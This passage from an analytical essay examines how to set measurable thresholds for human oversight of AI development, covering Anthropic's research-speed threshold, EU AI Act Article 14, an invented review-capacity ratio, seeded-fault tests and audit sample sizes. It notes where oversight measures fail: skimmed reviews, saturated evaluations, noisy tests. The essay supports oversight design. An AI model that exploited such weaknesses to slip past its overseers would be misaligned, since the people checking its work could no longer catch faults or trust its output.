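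The policy also doesn't specify which kind of speed to measure. Researchers' labour is only one input to progress. Cotra estimates that doubling the overall pace requires better algorithms to arrive two to three times as fast. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times, and by more as the easy ideas run out. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. That figure and METR's 1.9 could therefore describe the same company, and a rule that mentioned only "a doubling of research speed" would leave people arguing about which one counted.

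In May, METR (2026) reviewed the equivalent section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that its staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based on other evidence. Tests of the models had also become less useful. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's best task-based evaluations had saturated, meaning models scored too high for the tests to show further improvement. Anthropic had also changed the threshold itself, as the contents of its *Risk Report* (2026) show. That may have been an improvement, but it makes successive reports harder to compare.

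The consequences of meeting the threshold are also loosely defined. Anthropic plans to record all critical development activity, use AI to look for dangerous behaviour by people and AI systems, and do more demanding security and alignment work. In its filing it was still "evaluating the implications". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company is preparing a separate policy on the pace of research, which would be a natural place to set a baseline, a list of models to count and a rule for doubtful cases.

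### Oversight without a number in the EU AI Act

A lawmaker can also leave the number out on purpose. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit and policing, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, notice when it malfunctions, stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. The oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context.

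The article sets no number for how much overseers must understand or how many errors they must catch. Its only number is the requirement that at least two competent people separately verify a match from certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other features. Bodkin and colleagues also observe that the law does not specify very well how much overseers must understand.

This flexibility is useful because one number could hardly suit both a system that sorts job applications and one that controls a power grid, and a duty in general terms doesn't go out of date when the technology changes. But a company that breaks the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, and an inspector would struggle to justify such a fine for a shortfall that nobody has defined. Inspectors may therefore focus on violations they can easily prove, such as a missing stop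 button.

Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for those built into products that other EU safety laws cover, so nobody has experience enforcing it yet. It also governs how people use finished systems, so it would not require an AI company's engineers to understand the code that goes into its next model.

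### An invented threshold for code review

A rule for AI development could start with the ratio of oversight demand to oversight capacity. In a hypothetical example, a company has 40 reviewers who can each spend 15 hours a week on review, which gives it 600 hours of capacity. Its agents produce 3,000 code changes a week, and an adequate review takes 12 minutes on average.

ratio = (changes × minutes per change ÷ 60) ÷ (reviewers × hours each)

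The 3,000 changes need 600 hours, so the ratio is 1.0. The rule forbids the company from adding agents while the ratio is above 1.

| Situation | Changes for people to review | Hours needed | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 3,000 | 600 | 1.0 |
| Agents produce 50% more | 4,500 | 900 | 1.5 |
| AI triage removes 30% of them | 3,150 | 630 | 1.05 |
| Reviewers cut each review to 8 minutes | 3,150 | 420 | 0.7 |

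A ratio of 1.5 is a clear breach, because people would have to leave a third of the work unchecked or rush all of it. Only a large error in the inputs would change that conclusion. The ratio of 1.05 after AI triage is much harder to act on, because it would fall to 1.0 if an adequate review took 34 seconds less than the company had assumed.

The company could measure its average review time that precisely. If individual reviews vary with a standard deviation of 12 minutes, timing about 1,700 of them would give the average to within 34 seconds, and the reviewers complete more than 1,700 a week. But these timings wouldn't show how long reviews should take, which is what the rule requires. In the last row, the reviewers have started to skim, so putting their actual times into the formula would suggest that the company had plenty of spare capacity even though its oversight had become worse.

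The ratio also treats the 1,350 changes that the AI triage removes as needing no oversight. If one in 200 of them contains a serious fault, nearly seven such faults a week go through unreviewed. The triage software may still be right to remove those changes, since people might have missed the faults too, but the ratio can't be used to check this.

The rule therefore needs a seeded-error test as well as the ratio. The evaluator should plant the faults before the triage, so that any fault the software wrongly passes counts as a miss. Using the two measures together also helps identify the problem. A high ratio with a good catch rate suggests that the backlog is growing but the reviews are still sound, or that 12 minutes is too generous. A low ratio with a poor catch rate suggests skimming, poor triage or reviewers who don't understand the code.

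### Errors in a test with fifty faults

Suppose the company must catch at least 40 of 50 planted faults, or 80%. Luck affects the result, because a team that catches 85% of faults in the long run will catch more in some sets of 50 and fewer in others. If all faults are equally hard to catch and each catch is independent of the others, the binomial distribution gives the team's chance of passing.

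| Share of faults the team really catches | Chance of passing, 40 of 50 | Chance of passing, 160 of 200 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 8% | under 1% |
| 75% | 26% | 6% |
| 80% | 58% | 54% |
| 85% | 88% | 98% |
| 90% | 99% | nearly 100% |

When the pass mark is 80%, a good team that catches 85% of faults fails a 50-fault test about 12% of the time, and a poor team that catches 75% passes about 26% of the time. With 200 faults, these error rates fall to about 2% and 6%. Adding faults doesn't help much with a team whose true rate is exactly 80%, but a mistake about that team matters least.

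A 12% error rate adds up when the test is repeated. A team that always catches 85% of faults and takes the test every quarter has a 40% chance of failing at least once a year. The share of failing teams that are good depends on how common poor teams are. If one team in ten catches 75% and the rest catch 85%, about 59% of the teams that fail a 50-fault test are good ones. A regulator that stopped work after every failure would stop good teams more often than poor ones, and companies could fairly complain. With a 200-fault test, only about 17% of the failing teams would be good.

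A simple remedy would be to give failing teams a second test and stop work only if they fail again. This would cut the chance of stopping a good team from 12% to about 1.4%, but it would also cut the chance of stopping a poor team from 74% to 54%, so nearly half of the poor teams would carry on. For a rule meant to prevent a catastrophe, the second test would probably do more harm than good.

Planting more faults is a better remedy, but it takes time. If the evaluator plants faults in 1% of the 4,500 weekly changes, 50 faults take just over a week and 200 take between four and five weeks. A rate of 0.1% would be closer to how rare serious faults really are, but 200 faults would then take 44 weeks, and the company might have replaced its agents more than once by then. A regulator therefore has to trade off speed, precision and realism when choosing a test.

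The calculation also overstates the test's precision. Real faults differ in difficulty, and if several planted faults are of a kind the team doesn't know, the team will tend to miss them together. Fifty faults then provide less information than fifty independent ones would. Because the faults are spread over 40 reviewers, most reviewers see only one or two, so the result describes the team and reveals almost nothing about any individual.

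### How many audits are enough

Comprehension audits take far longer than tests with planted faults, so their samples are even smaller. Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many randomly chosen pieces of work auditors must examine to find at least one failure.

| Share of work that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
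| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

If a share *f* of the work would fail, the chance that *n* audits find at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Bodkin and colleagues consider 17 audits per quarter a modest budget, and they expect it to give good confidence of noticing a widespread loss of understanding. They are right if 25% of the work would fail an audit. At lower failure rates, they acknowledge, auditors would have to use warning signs to choose what to examine.

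A clean result is less reassuring than one might expect from the 99% figure. If 17 audits find no failures, the company can be 95% confident only that less than about 16% of its work would fail, because at a 16% failure rate the chance of 17 clean audits is about 5% ((1 − 0.16)¹⁷ ≈ 0.05). Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 audits without a failure. At about 45 hours of auditors' time each, that is more than 2,600 hours, compared with about 770 for the 17.

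These figures also assume that auditors recognise every team that doesn't understand its work. If they recognised only half of these teams, the chance of finding a failure in 17 audits would drop from 99% to 90% when a quarter of the work is bad. If the auditors found one failure in 17, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to 29%, so the audits could not reliably show whether to apply a rule such as "pause all development if more than 10% of the work fails".

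Bodkin and colleagues avoid much of this problem because a single failure blocks only the releases that depend on the affected work. The auditors have to be right about that work, but they don't need an estimate for the rest of the company. Wider restrictions come only after repeated failures, which are also stronger evidence of a wider problem. Small samples are a serious weakness only when someone uses them as proof that the whole company is doing well.

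### Limits, trends and inspections

The precision a measure needs depends on what happens when it crosses a threshold. An *absolute limit* stops the work when the measure reaches a fixed value. A *trend limit* takes effect when a company does worse than it did in the past. An *inspection trigger* only prompts a closer look. The table applies each to the invented company, with faults planted in 1% of its changes.

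| | Absolute limit | Trend limit | Inspection trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Example | Stop releases if reviewers catch fewer than 160 of 200 faults | Stop adding agents if the catch rate is about 5 points below last year's | Send an auditor if reviewers catch fewer than 42 of 50 faults |
| Precision needed | High, and the score must mean the same at every company | High for changes, but the score need not be comparable between companies | Low |
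| Delay | Four to five weeks | About seven weeks, once a baseline exists | Just over a week |
| Cost of a false alarm | Releases stop until the team passes a new test | Growth stops while the company investigates | About 45 hours for auditors and 7 for the company, if the inspection is a comprehension audit |

An absolute limit is the easiest kind to explain but the hardest to justify, because someone has to show that 80% is the right level and that planted faults are about as hard to find as real ones. Evaluators at different companies also have to use equally difficult faults. Airport screeners caught a larger share of fictional threats than of real ones, so people who catch 80% of planted faults might catch unacceptably few real ones.

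Trend limits don't require a decision about the right level, so they suit measures that are better at comparisons than at absolute values, such as workload ratings. But a comparison between two noisy scores is noisier than either score. With 50 faults in each period and a true catch rate of 85%, chance alone can produce a difference of 14 points. Detecting a fall from 85% to 75%, with about a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 5% risk of missing the fall, takes roughly 300 faults in each period. The planted faults must also be equally hard to catch in both periods.

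The baseline is another problem for a trend limit, which restricts how much a result may change over time. A company that starts at 60% and stays there never breaches the limit. A company that loses three points every quarter won't breach a limit of five points per quarter either, although it loses 12 points in a year, so the rule has to compare each result with a fixed starting point. Anthropic's threshold is also a trend limit, and Brinsa reports that a relatively slow stretch before late 2025 may have made the later speed-up look larger than it was.

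An inspection trigger can use a much cruder measure because a mistake does little harm. If catching fewer than 42 of 50 faults triggers an inspection, a team that catches 75% of faults is inspected 91% of the time. A good team that catches 85% is inspected 33% of the time. That rate would be intolerable if the trigger stopped the work, but it is acceptable if an inspection takes a few hours. Review comments, queue lengths and the ratio of demand to capacity could also serve as triggers, although none of them is sound enough to justify a pause without further evidence.

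Inspections take auditors' time. If 20 good teams took the 50-fault test every month, between six and seven would fall below 42 by chance. Full comprehension audits of those teams would take about 300 hours a month, which is nearly two full-time auditors' work, and would find mostly competent people. A short first check, such as reading a sample of recent reviews, could reduce those hours considerably.

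The more serious objection is that an inspection doesn't slow anything down by itself. If the company can postpone it, or nobody has decided what happens after a bad result, the trigger adds little to the published figures, which don't oblige anyone to act. A regulator could treat an overdue inspection as failed until it takes place, as in a comprehension audit. A company that wanted to keep releasing models would then have a reason to let the auditors in quickly.
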